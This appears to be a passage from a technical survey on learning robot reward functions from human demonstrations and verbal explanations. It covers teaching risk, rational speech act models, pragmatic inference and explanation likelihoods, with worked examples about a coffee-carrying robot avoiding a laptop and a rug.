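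A language model can easily guess assigned preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The designers acknowledge that FLEX fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and those are the ones a robot most needs explained.

### When the learner lacks the feature

Suppose the teacher cares about the charging cable on the floor, but the learner has no feature for cables. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) worked out how much this can hurt the learner's performance. They represent what the learner can see with a matrix A, which they call its worldview. The learner sees only Aφ(s) instead of the teacher's feature vector φ(s). In the simplest case, A deletes some of the entries of φ(s).

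Let w be the true weights, scaled so that the vector has length 1. The teaching risk is

ρ(A; w) = max ⟨w, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

Each v is a change in features that the learner can't see, and ⟨w, v⟩ is how much that change matters to the teacher. If A deletes some features, ρ is the length of the part of w on those features. It is 0 when the learner sees everything that matters and 1 when it sees none of it.

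Suppose a learner copies the teacher perfectly as far as it can tell, so that both collect the same amount of every feature it sees. Let μ_T and μ_L be their full feature totals. Then

|true return of teacher − true return of learner| ≤ ρ × ‖μ_T − μ_L‖.

If the learner matches the features it sees only to within ε, the bound becomes ε/σ + ρD. Here D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales differences that the learner can see. More demonstrations can reduce ε but don't change ρ.

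In a small example without the rug, the teacher's penalties are 1 per step, 2 for passing the laptop and 2 for crossing the cable. The weight vector (−1, −2, −2) has length 3, so a learner without a cable feature has a teaching risk of 2/3. Suppose there are two detours of 4 steps, both clear of the laptop, and one of them crosses the cable. The teacher takes the clear one, but the learner can't tell them apart and may take the one that crosses the cable. Their feature totals differ by one cable crossing, so the bound is 2/3 in scaled units, or 2 points, which is exactly what the learner loses by crossing the cable. If the teacher instead had no penalty for the laptop and a penalty of 4 for the cable, with the step penalty unchanged, the risk would be 0.97.

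A feature missing from the worldview in effect gets a weight of zero, whatever the teacher says or leaves out. A hard mask has the same effect on a feature the learner could have used. Masking the rug when the truth is Both also leaves a teaching risk of 2/3.

Haug and colleagues also show that a perfect demonstration can be the wrong one to give. In their example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can recognise only the middle cell. The best policy goes to the right end and stays near it. A policy that goes to the left end visits the middle cell just as often, so the learner may follow that policy instead and collect the worst rewards. If the teacher instead moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst the learner can do is move between the middle cell and the one to its left.

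The proposed remedy is for the teacher to add features to the learner's worldview. In each round, the teacher picks the available feature that reduces ρ most, then gives demonstrations again. On grid worlds with 100 features, this worked consistently better than adding features at random. It did nearly as well as choosing the feature that gave the best performance in simulation, which took much longer to compute. The learner's performance also varied less as ρ fell. The bound was pessimistic, since many learners with a fairly high ρ still did well.

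A teacher needs to know both w and A to calculate the risk. A program can have both, but a person in a kitchen usually doesn't know that the robot has no feature for cables, and the robot doesn't know w. If the person says "because of the cable", FLEX could write the missing feature, provided its scene description includes a cable. But if the person says "laptop" and means the cable, the robot gets no unfamiliar word to show that a feature is missing. A robot that asks about the features it is unsure of also can't ask about one it doesn't have.

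## Modelling a teacher who chooses what to say and show

The methods for named features decide in advance what it means when the teacher doesn't mention a feature. For instance, if the teacher doesn't mention the rug, a hard mask sets its cost to zero, and the swaps of Peng and colleagues treat it as irrelevant to the comparison. A learner can instead infer what the omission means from what else the teacher could have said, as people do all the time. If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", Bob concludes that she left a few, because if she had eaten them all, "all" would have been just as easy to say and more precise. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of such inferences in 1975, and Frank and Goodman turned the idea into a probability model in 2012. Their model is now part of a family called the rational speech act (RSA) framework.

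### The rational speech act model

The model has three layers. The teacher is what linguists call the speaker, and the learner is the listener. Let u be a statement and θ a reward.

1. A literal learner keeps every reward that makes the statement true and discards the rest:

   L₀(θ | u) ∝ 1 if u is true under θ, and 0 otherwise.

2. The teacher prefers statements that would lead a literal learner to the right reward:

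   S₁(u | θ) ∝ exp(β_S ln L₀(θ | u)).

3. A pragmatic learner assumes that the teacher chose the statement in this way, and applies Bayes' rule:

   L₁(θ | u) ∝ S₁(u | θ) P(θ).

The speaker rationality β_S sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative statements, just as β sets how strongly the teacher prefers high-reward routes. At β_S = 1, the teacher picks each statement in proportion to the probability that a literal learner would assign to the true reward after hearing it. The teacher never says anything false, because a literal learner who heard a false statement would assign the true reward a probability of zero.

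Suppose the teacher in the coffee room chooses from the same three statements as in the chosen-message reading: "laptop", "rug" and "both". The detours have left Laptop, Rug and Both equally probable. The statement "laptop" is true under Laptop and Both, so a literal learner who hears it gives each of those two a probability of 0.5.

A teacher with the reward Laptop still has to say "laptop". A teacher with the reward Both can still say "laptop", "rug" or "both", but no longer chooses them with equal probability. Hearing "laptop" or "rug" would lead a literal learner to give Both a probability of 0.5, while hearing "both" would lead it to give Both a probability of 1. Dividing these three values by their sum, 2, gives the teacher a probability of 0.25 of saying "laptop", 0.25 of saying "rug" and 0.5 of saying "both".

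| Candidate reward | Literal learner, after "laptop" | Teacher says "laptop" | Teacher says "rug" | Teacher says "both" | Pragmatic learner, after "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rug | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The pragmatic learner assigns probability 0.8 to Laptop and 0.2 to Both, because a teacher who minded both objects would often have said so. The "teacher says" columns give the explanation likelihood, so a maximum-likelihood learner can use them directly. Under the literal model, the word "laptop" is equally likely for Laptop and Both, while under the pragmatic model it is four times as likely for Laptop.

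The odds of 4 to 1 depend on β_S. In this example, the odds of Laptop over Both are 2 + 2^β_S. At β_S = 0 the model reduces to the chosen-message reading, with odds of 3 to 1, and at β_S = 4 the odds are 18 to 1. As β_S grows without limit, the pragmatic learner becomes certain that the rug carries no penalty, which is the result a hard mask gives. The odds also rise if the teacher expects a pragmatic learner and chooses words accordingly. Modelling this with another round of the same calculation raises the probability of Laptop from 0.8 to 0.875.

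The odds also depend on the list of statements. If the teacher had the option of saying "only the laptop" or "only the rug", a teacher with the reward Laptop would usually prefer "only the laptop", and plain "laptop" would favour Laptop over Both by just 1.3 to 1. Even without those options, the odds fall to 3 to 1 if naming two objects takes enough extra effort to halve the weight of "both". The designer has to choose the list of statements and the weight given to effort before the learner hears anything, and neither is a fact about the teacher's reward.

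### Instructions and descriptions

The RSA teacher wants the learner to hold accurate beliefs. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers et al., 2022) assumes instead that the teacher wants the learner to earn a high reward. What the teacher should say then depends on the range of situations the learner will act in. "Take the long way" is enough for a robot that will cross this one room once, but a robot that will work all over the house needs to be told about laptops.

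They call the number of decisions the learner will make the horizon, H. The first decision is in a situation the teacher can see, and the others are in situations the teacher can't. The value of a statement is

U = (1/H) × (expected reward now) + (1 − 1/H) × (expected reward in a random future situation).

Their test case is a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures, and its value is the sum of the values of its colour and texture. Green is worth 2, spotted 1, striped −1 and blue −2, while red and solid are worth 0. The guide can give an instruction, which names one of the nine kinds of mushroom, or a description, which gives the value of one feature. A tourist who hears an instruction takes the named mushroom if it is available and otherwise picks at random.

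In simulations, instructions earned the most at H = 1, and descriptions did better at longer horizons. In one patch where the best mushroom was spotted and red, a simulated guide with a short horizon pointed the tourist to that mushroom. With a longer horizon, the guide warned against blue. At an even longer horizon, it described green, which made no difference in that patch but mattered most elsewhere. When patches contained more mushrooms, instructions kept their advantage up to longer horizons, because a single feature value then seldom identifies the best mushroom.

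A pragmatic learner infers the reward by inverting this model of the teacher. If it doesn't know H, it can infer H and the reward together. An instruction suggests that the teacher is thinking about the present patch, so the learner generalises cautiously from it, while a description suggests that the teacher is thinking further ahead.

Sumers and colleagues then asked people to be the guide. They recruited 119 participants, trained them on the feature values, and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists, who would visit zero, one or three further patches. Participants chose one message per tourist from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. Of the 2,772 messages, 1,203 were instructions and 1,569 were descriptions. Participants favoured instructions when the tourist had no further patches to visit and descriptions otherwise,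 as the model predicted.

The researchers gave each message to several learners and measured the average reward a learner would earn in a random patch. They also measured regret, the reward a learner lost over 25 choices by not always taking the best mushroom. For this measure, the learner started from what the message had taught it and kept learning by trial and error.

| Learner | Average reward per patch (maximum 1.75) | Regret after 25 choices |
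|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A single message took the best learner just over halfway to the maximum. The learner that inferred H earned a slightly higher average reward than the one that knew it, which suggests that participants did not follow the horizon exactly as the theory prescribes. The pragmatic learners had a small advantage in this test because Sumers and colleagues chose the speaker rationality (3) that worked best on these same messages.

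The average also combines different results for instructions and descriptions, which matters for explanations. Compared with literal reading, pragmatic inference gained 0.42 per patch on instructions and lost 0.07 on descriptions. It gained on instructions because a literal learner draws no conclusion about the reward from "take the spotted red one", while a pragmatic learner works out which rewards would make that advice good, much as IRL does with a demonstrated choice.

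The loss on descriptions comes from an error in the teacher model. A teacher who cares only about the tourist's reward should exaggerate, for example by calling spotted +2 when it is +1, but the participants almost always told the truth. A learner that expected exaggeration still gave +2 a substantial probability after being told "spotted is +1". Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth to the model, which the RSA teacher in the coffee room already has. But "because of the laptop" is closer to a description than to an instruction, and this experiment gives no evidence that pragmatic inference helps with descriptions.

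### Words as evidence about the action and the reward

Real requests often mix the two types. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the expensive one. The choice of flight suggests that the customer likes JetBlue, expensive flights, or both. The wording favours the first explanation, because the customer could have said "the expensive flight".

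Their speaker model has one part for each kind of evidence:

P(u | θ) = q P_action(u | θ) + (1 − q) P_reward(u | θ).

The action part assumes that the customer has the best available option in mind and picks words that would lead a listener to it. The reward part assumes that the words describe the customer's preferences regardless of which options are available. The weight q measures how much the customer is thinking only of the present choice. Earlier systems that learned rewards from commands, including those of MacGlashan and Fu, correspond to q = 1, where words matter only because they identify an action.

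Suppose the teacher in the coffee room says "Take the route that avoids the laptop". The teacher could also have said "avoids the rug" or "avoids both", and each phrase identifies the detour equally well, so the action part is 1/3 under all three candidates. If the reward part uses the RSA probabilities from the table, it is 1 under Laptop, 0 under Rug and 0.25 under Both. With q = 0.5, the sentence is 4 times as likely under Laptop as under Rug, and 2.3 times as likely under Laptop as under Both. Rug remains possible because the teacher may have mentioned the laptop only as a landmark.

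To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers in a flight-booking game. One player received random preferences over eight features and described the flight they wanted from a set of three. The other tried to book that flight, and did better by learning preferences that also applied to the next set. The game produced 2,568 utterances. The researchers held back the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation, so the results come from pairs who communicated unusually well. They measured how often each learner, using its inferred reward, picked the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three.

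| Learner | Correct choices on new sets |
|---|---|
| Action part only | 52.8% |
| Reward part only | 57.8% |
| Both parts, q = 0.5 | 59.1% |
| Knows one feature weight exactly, nothing else | 43.0% |
| Knows three feature weights exactly, nothing else | 60.2% |

The combined learner beat each of the others by a statistically significant margin, although it gained only 1.3 points over the reward part alone. The reward part contributed most when the learner had few utterances to learn from, because people mention the features they feel most strongly about. The action part caught up over several rounds. People tend to repeat the same salient features, while each new choice also gives evidence about features they don't mention.

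Lin and colleagues found that choosing the better single part in each round, which requires knowing the answer, would have reached 62.9 per cent. A fixed q therefore wastes some evidence, but it is hard to tell which part an utterance such as "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" belongs to. They also tried a pragmatic version of the reward part, in which the speaker reasons about what a listener would infer about the reward, but it didn't improve the results.

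### Demonstrations as messages

A teacher can also choose a demonstration for what it communicates. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this with three steps that match the RSA layers. A person who is simply doing the task follows the Boltzmann rule. An observer who assumes this applies Bayes' rule to get P_observing(θ | τ), the probability of each reward after seeing trajectory τ. A person who is showing the task picks trajectories that would lead this observer to the right reward:

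P_showing(τ | θ) ∝ P_observing(θ | τ)^κ,

where κ measures how hard the teacher tries to be informative.

In the original coffee room, a teacher cannot use a demonstration to distinguish the laptop from the rug, because each route avoids both or neither. Suppose we add a third route, 5 steps long, that crosses the rug but avoids the laptop. A teacher with the reward Laptop can take this route to show that the rug is harmless. With β = κ = 1 and equal priors on Laptop, Rug and Both, the probabilities for that teacher are as follows.

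| Route | Return under Laptop | Probability when doing | Probability when showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 2 steps | −6 | 0.090 | 0.200 |
| Detour, 4 steps | −4 | 0.665 | 0.200 |
| Over the rug, 5 steps | −5 | 0.245 | 0.600 |

If the teacher takes the ordinary detour anyway, a learner that assumes showing will treat this as evidence against Laptop. The detour favours Rug over Laptop by 2.4 to 1 under the showing model and by 1.3 to 1 under the doing model. Avoiding the rug becomes informative, just as not mentioning it is informative in speech. If the teacher was only carrying coffee, the inference is wrong. A later section covers how much harm such mistakes do.

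The showing model changes one term of the demonstration likelihood. It replaces MLIRL's product of Boltzmann probabilities π(a | s) for the separate actions with P_showing(τ | θ), a probability for the whole path. The prior and Bayes' rule stay the same. P_showing takes a lot of computation because its denominator includes every path the teacher could have taken, and computing P_observing involves every candidate reward. Ho and colleagues kept this manageable by using a few discrete rewards and excluding long or very improbable paths.

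Two experiments compared people who were doing a task with people who were showing how to do it. In the first, 59 participants had to reach one of three goals on a grid. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, participants who were showing took the less ambiguous path on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were doing. The second experiment had 58 participants and used coloured tiles that were either safe or lost the participant 2 points. Participants who were showing walked over more kinds of safe tile and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were doing. Both groups earned equally many points, so showing did not reduce the reward in this game, unlike taking the 5-step route.

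Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to standard MLIRL, which assumes that people are just doing the task. It recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing, so a learner can benefit from a good teacher without modelling the teaching. The coffee room example suggests why, since one trip over the rug already favours Laptop over Both by 5.8 to 1 and over Rug by about 41 to 1 under the ordinary Boltzmann likelihood.

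### Weighing the message against its cost

The showing formula rates paths only by what they communicate, so the teacher in the table takes the worst route a fifth of the time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL) again accounts for the reward lost by taking a worse path. It describes a game between a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward, although only the human knows what it is. The human therefore has a reason to teach, but only as far as teaching increases that shared reward.

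In the paper's example, a human makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes some on its own. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human can make two of either or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot then concludes that the human much prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

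An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only at θ = 0.5. In the best joint solution, the human does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), are worth as much as 51 of each.

Larger problems need an approximation. With linear rewards, the simulated human picks the demonstration that maximises

R(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

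where φ(τ) is the demonstration's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much the message counts. On a grid with several areas of high reward, an expert went to the best one and stayed there, while this teacher visited more than one. Across 500 random rewards, a robot running maximum-entropy IRL lost less reward after these demonstrations than after expert ones. It learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't separate rewards that share the same best path. All the teachers were programs.

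Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the learner instead. They keep the Boltzmann product and add a factor for the whole set of demonstrations D:

P(D | θ) ∝ exp(−λ × gap(D, θ)) × Π π(a | s).

To find the gap, the learner works out which set of demonstrations the same size as D would teach θ best, then compares how informative the two sets are. At λ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary Bayesian IRL. The extra factor also removes the assumption that demonstrations are independent, because a good teacher wouldn't show the same thing twice.

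The learner has to find the best teaching set for every candidate reward, so speed matters. On 9 × 9 grids, Brown and Niekum's method took about a second and left the learner with the wrong action in 0.7 per cent of states. An earlier method took nearly three hours in its most thorough setting and left 19 per cent wrong. In a simulated ball-sorting task, the learner with the extra factor needed fewer demonstrations than standard Bayesian IRL. But the same teaching algorithm generated those demonstrations, so the teacher matched the learner's assumption exactly.

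*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) varied the teacher and the learner separately in a small game of drawing coloured balls. Drawing an orange ball and then a pink one achieved two goals at once, so it didn't reveal which goal the teacher wanted. Teachers trained to be understood avoided that pair, and learners learned faster from them. Pragmatic learners did best, provided the teacher was trained this way. The results are preliminary, and both teacher and learner were programs.

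### Language models as teacher models and learners

The RSA calculation needs a list of possible statements and a rule for when each is true. These are easy to write for three phrases about a coffee room but very hard to write for open conversation. Abi Nader and colleagues say it is infeasible to model directly how people produce free-form utterances from what they have seen and what they want. In their driving system, two language models act as the listener. They turn an utterance into an estimated shift in the reward weights, with a confidence score for each feature, and the learner treats the shift as a noisy measurement. Any reasoning about what the passenger left unsaid then happens inside the language models, where a designer can't set β_S or inspect the alternatives.

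Other recent systems use a language model to estimate the probability of the evidence, then apply Bayes' rule in ordinary code. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model proposes hypotheses about what an agent prefers, then estimates in a separate call for each hypothesis how likely the agent's action would be if that hypothesis were true. *AutoToM* (2025) extends this to networks of beliefs, goals and observations, with a language model estimating each conditional probability. A designer could use the same method to estimate how likely a person who minds both objects is to say "because of the laptop". This estimate would replace the 0.25 in the RSA table. It would reflect what the model has learned about how people talk, which may not fit the particular teacher.

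Language models also have trouble with this kind of inference. *PragReST* (2026) cites several studies in which they struggled to get beyond the literal meaning of a sentence. It trains a model to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. This training shifted the model's preference from literal interpretations towards intended ones. However, the model judged its own answers during training, which could have reinforced its mistaken ideas about what people imply.

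Teachers may also have aims other than informing the learner. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) applies an RSA-style model of polite speech to language models. In it, a speaker giving feedback balances being informative, being kind and making a good impression. A polite teacher in someone else's house might mention the laptop but not the host's rug. If every teacher with the reward Both did so, the word "laptop" would be equally probable under Laptop and Both, and the pragmatic learner would again give each a probability of 0.5.

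## Combining demonstrations and explanations in one likelihood

A learner that has seen three detours and heard one sentence needs a single score for each candidate reward. It can get one from the chain rule of probability. If D is the demonstrations and E the explanations, then for any reward θ

P(D, E | θ) = P(D | θ) × P(E | D, θ),

and taking logarithms gives

L(θ) = log P(D | θ) + log P(E | D, θ).

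The first term is the ordinary log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The second is the explanation likelihood, which is the probability that a teacher with reward θ who behaved as in D would explain that behavior as in E. The chain rule holds for any teacher, so the assumptions about the teacher come only from the formula chosen for each term.

Suppose the teacher speaks once, after the third detour. The table shows the likelihood of the detours multiplied by the probability of "I went round because of the laptop" under each of two models. In the counterfactual model, the teacher claims that they would have gone straight without the laptop. In soft feature naming, the teacher chooses between the words "laptop" and "rug" and tends to name the object with the larger penalty.

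| Candidate reward | Three detours | Detours and counterfactual statement | Detours and soft feature naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.683 | 0.602 | 0.671 |
| Rug | 0.683 | 0.081 | 0.012 |
| Both | 0.683 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| Neither | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 |

Laptop scores highest under each model, and Both comes second with a little over half Laptop's score. The models differ in how strongly the teacher's sentence favours Laptop over Rug, with odds of 7.4 to 1 under the counterfactual model and 54.6 to 1 under soft naming. The counterfactual model compares two routes whose returns differ by 2 points, which gives odds of e². Soft naming compares two penalties that differ by 4 points, which gives odds of e⁴. The teacher gave neither number, so the difference comes entirely from the designer's choice of model.

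Only the ratios between scores in the same column are meaningful, because each model spreads its probability over a different list of things the teacher could have said. Laptop's higher score under soft naming (0.671) than under the counterfactual model (0.602) is therefore no reason to prefer soft naming.

### Why the explanation depends on the behaviour

Simplifying the second term to P(E | θ), as Model 0 did for commands, can reverse the conclusion when E is an explanation. Suppose the teacher goes straight once and says "Sorry, that was a mistake." Assume that teachers apologise half the time after taking the worse route and one time in a hundred after taking the better one. A teacher with the reward Laptop goes straight and apologises with probability 0.119 × 0.5 = 0.060. A teacher with the reward Neither does so with probability 0.881 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the evidence favours Laptop by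 6.8 to 1.

If the learner ignores which route the teacher took, it has to use the overall chance of an apology, which is 0.068 under both rewards. The apology then carries no information, so the only evidence is the straight trip, which favours Neither by 7.4 to 1.

Ignoring the explanation's dependence on the demonstration can also count the behaviour twice. A truthful teacher says "I went round because of the laptop" only after going round, so P(E | θ) already includes the chance of a detour. After one detour and one such sentence, the odds of Laptop over Neither under soft naming should be 14.5 to 1, but multiplying P(D | θ) by P(E | θ) gives 107 to 1.

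*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) keeps the link between words and actions by adding a plan to the model. A person with a goal forms a joint plan for themselves and a robot assistant, and both the person's movements and their requests come from that plan. Words and actions are independent once the plan is known, but not when only the goal is known. In one example, the person asks for "the red key" while several are in reach. If the person is heading for one door, they probably want the key that fits the plan they are already carrying out, so the robot can work out which key they mean.

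The robot in that system updates its beliefs using only what the person does and says. If it also treated its own actions as part of the person's plan, it could conclude from having stood still that the person didn't need help. In the coffee room, the robot would make the same mistake if it copied the detour and then counted its own trip as a fourth demonstration.

### The gradient and the algorithm

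Because the objective is a sum, so is its gradient:

∇L = ∇ log P(D | θ) + Σ_E ∇ log P(e | D, θ),

where the first part is the MLIRL gradient and the sum in the second part runs over the explanations e. For soft naming of the laptop, with p the probability of the word "laptop", the second part adds β(1 − p) to the gradient for the laptop's cost a and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for the rug's cost b.

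At a = b = 2 with β = 1, the three detours raise both costs at a rate of 0.36, while the word raises a and lowers b at a rate of 0.5. Their combined effect is that a rises at 0.86 and b falls at 0.14. The learner now has information about both a + b, from the detours, and a − b, from the word. The laptop's cost still grows without limit, so the designer has to add a prior or a cap.

The full procedure repeats steps 2 to 4.

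1. Turn each explanation into a formal claim. Record which demonstration it refers to and which changed situation, if any, it describes.
2. Plan with the current θ, in the real room and in every changed one, to obtain Q, the policy and their derivatives.
3. Compute the probability of each demonstrated action, and of each explanation given the behaviour it refers to.
4. Add the gradients and move θ a small step uphill.
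5. Stop when the probability of data kept out of the fit no longer rises.

Soft naming needs no extra planning in step 2, because its formula uses only the costs and features of routes the learner already has.

### Reward-rational choice

Writing a separate formula for every kind of feedback is laborious. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a single recipe. They treat each piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options C, with a grounding function ψ that ties every option to robot behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is

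P(c | θ) = exp(βR(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(βR(ψ(c′))),

where c′ runs over all the options in C. If an option corresponds to several trajectories, the formula uses their average return.

A teacher giving a comparison chooses between two trajectories, while a teacher giving a demonstration chooses among all the trajectories they could have taken. Switching the robot off is also a choice, since the teacher could have done nothing, and "off" corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot stays where it stopped. A sentence such as "Avoid the rug" corresponds to all the trajectories that stay off the rug, each equally likely.

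Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying these probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. They state that this requires the observations to be independent once the reward is known. An explanation of a demonstration violates that condition unless the set of options or the grounding depends on what the teacher did.

To fit an explanation into the recipe, the designer has to supply the list of explanations the teacher could have given, the behaviour each one stands for, and a β. Specifying the behaviour is the difficult part. In the coffee room, "because of the laptop" would naturally stand for the routes that avoid the laptop, and "because of the rug" for the routes that avoid the rug. But the detour is the only route that avoids either object, so both explanations stand for it. They therefore have the same return, and each has a probability of 0.5 under every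 reward, so the learner learns nothing about the reward from hearing one of them.

A designer can avoid this problem by grounding the words in other rooms. For example, one room could have only a laptop on the straight route, and another only a rug. "Laptop" then means taking the detour in the first room and choosing a route at random in the second, and "rug" means the reverse. With the total return over both rooms, a teacher says "laptop" with probability 0.881 under Laptop, 0.119 under Rug and 0.5 under Both, so the odds of Laptop over Rug are 7.4 to 1. With the average return instead, the odds fall to 2.7 to 1.

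More fundamentally, the recipe assumes that people choose their words to produce a behaviour, but an explanation is a claim about why something happened, and people usually want such claims to be true. The mushroom guides in the experiment by Sumers and colleagues mostly told the truth even where exaggeration would have earned the tourist more. Jeon and colleagues accept that their formalism won't apply to every type of feedback, and they warn that a learner may assume the wrong set of options when the teacher hasn't been shown a list of them.

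They also point out that the type of feedback is itself a choice. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it or talk to it. By the same reasoning, a teacher who stops to explain a detour may think the detour looked odd, which is more likely if the straight route seemed the obvious choice. A likelihood that models only the teacher's words leaves out this evidence.

The recipe has practical limits as well. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, note that the set of all possible trajectories is often too large to sum over, and that a single choice can't express a ranking. Their method, LEOPARD, treats each demonstration as better than whatever the learning agent currently does. The denominator then contains only trajectories that the learner has actually recorded:

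P = exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))),

where τ′ runs over the recorded trajectories ranked below τ. LEOPARD alternates between fitting the reward and training the agent on it, so the demonstrations face stronger competition as the agent improves. Explanations that rank behaviour fit easily into this scheme. An explanation that names a feature would first have to become a ranking.

### Repeated reasons

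Suppose the teacher says "because of the laptop" after each of the three detours. If the learner treats the three sentences as independent, soft naming multiplies the odds of Laptop over Rug by 54.6 each time, to about 163,000 to 1. But the teacher may have formed one opinion and repeated it, in which case the odds should stay at 54.6 to 1, however often the teacher says it.

The chain rule applies here too, so the probability of each sentence should be conditional on the earlier ones. In a simple model, the teacher repeats the previous sentence out of habit with probability ρ and otherwise chooses a word afresh. The probability of hearing "laptop" again is ρ + (1 − ρ)p, where p is the probability of choosing "laptop" afresh.

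| Chance of repeating out of habit, ρ | Odds of Laptop over Rug after three identical sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | 163,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 207 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 67 to 1 |
| 1 | 54.6 to 1 |

Even a modest tendency to repeat oneself removes most of the apparent evidence. Under Rug, the teacher was unlikely to say "laptop" by mistake the first time, but a teacher who repeats themselves half the time could easily make the same mistake again.

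Demonstrations and explanations can also share an error. A teacher who wrongly believes that the laptop gives off dangerous heat will avoid it in demonstrations and give it as the reason in explanations. The two sources then agree, but we can't tell from their agreement whether the teacher would still object after learning the facts.

### Weighting the explanations

Designers often put a weight λ on the second term:

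L(θ) = log P(D | θ) + λ log P(E | D, θ).

When the weight on the explanations, λ, is 0, the learner ignores them. At λ = 1/3, three identical sentences count as one, which corrects the odds when a teacher repeats the same reason. The same weight would discard evidence from a teacher who gave three separate reasons.

If both likelihoods were right, the correct weight λ on the explanation likelihood would be 1, because the chain rule multiplies the two likelihoods without weighting either. A weight below 1 implies that the explanation model overstates how much the explanations reveal about the reward, perhaps because it ignores repetition or parser errors. If the weight is above 1, either the explanations are more reliable than the model assumes or the model overcounts the demonstrations.

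When the problem is noise, a separate β for explanations is a better remedy than λ. Under soft naming, halving β and setting λ to 0.5 both reduce the odds of Laptop over Rug from 54.6 to 7.4, but the odds of Laptop over Both are 1.8 with the halved β and only 1.4 with λ = 0.5. Only the halved β leaves the learner with a model of how people talk, because with λ = 0.5 the "probabilities" of saying "laptop" and "rug" under Laptop become 0.991 and 0.134, which add up to more than 1.

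In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied how to set β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave a person a known reward, asked for feedback based on it, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable, then used that β to infer unknown rewards. They tested this with seven people in a grid world with deliberately slippery controls, which made demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β instead of using a default of 1 improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner chose which kind of feedback to ask for.

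Setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If a teacher with the reward Rug says "laptop" by mistake, soft naming gives that word a probability of 0.018 at β = 1 and 0.0003 at β = 2. They advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available.

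The same calibration would work for explanations. Experimenters would tell people which penalties apply, have them carry the coffee, and record what they say. This would show how reliably people report a reward that someone else has specified, which may be easier than reporting their own.

To choose λ from data, the designer fits θ at several values of λ, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and compares how well each fit predicts behaviour that the learner hasn't seen. The score must not include λ, or the comparison would favour small weights. The new behaviour also has to come from other rooms, since behaviour in the original room can't separate Laptop, Rug and Both. With several teachers, holding out whole people is safer than holding out single sentences, since a teacher's favourite phrase would otherwise appear in both the training data and the test. Merker and colleagues tuned the reliability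 values in their method on a validation set of simulated feedback, so the tuning is only as good as the simulation's match to people.

### One best reward, a posterior or a constraint

Maximum likelihood selects Laptop in the table of combined scores, and would do so for any λ above zero, but the estimate alone doesn't show how close Both came. With equal priors, the posterior under the counterfactual model is 0.586 for Laptop, 0.333 for Both, 0.079 for Rug and 0.001 for Neither. Under soft naming, Laptop rises to 0.654 and Rug falls to 0.012, while Both stays at 0.333.

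The difference affects what the robot does when it comes to a room with two equally long routes, one of which crosses a rug. A robot that has settled on Laptop has no reason to prefer the bare floor. A robot that averages over the posterior expects crossing the rug to lower the reward by 0.98 points under the counterfactual model and 0.71 under soft naming, so it keeps off the rug. Doing so prevents a 2-point loss if the true reward is Both and makes no difference if it is Laptop.

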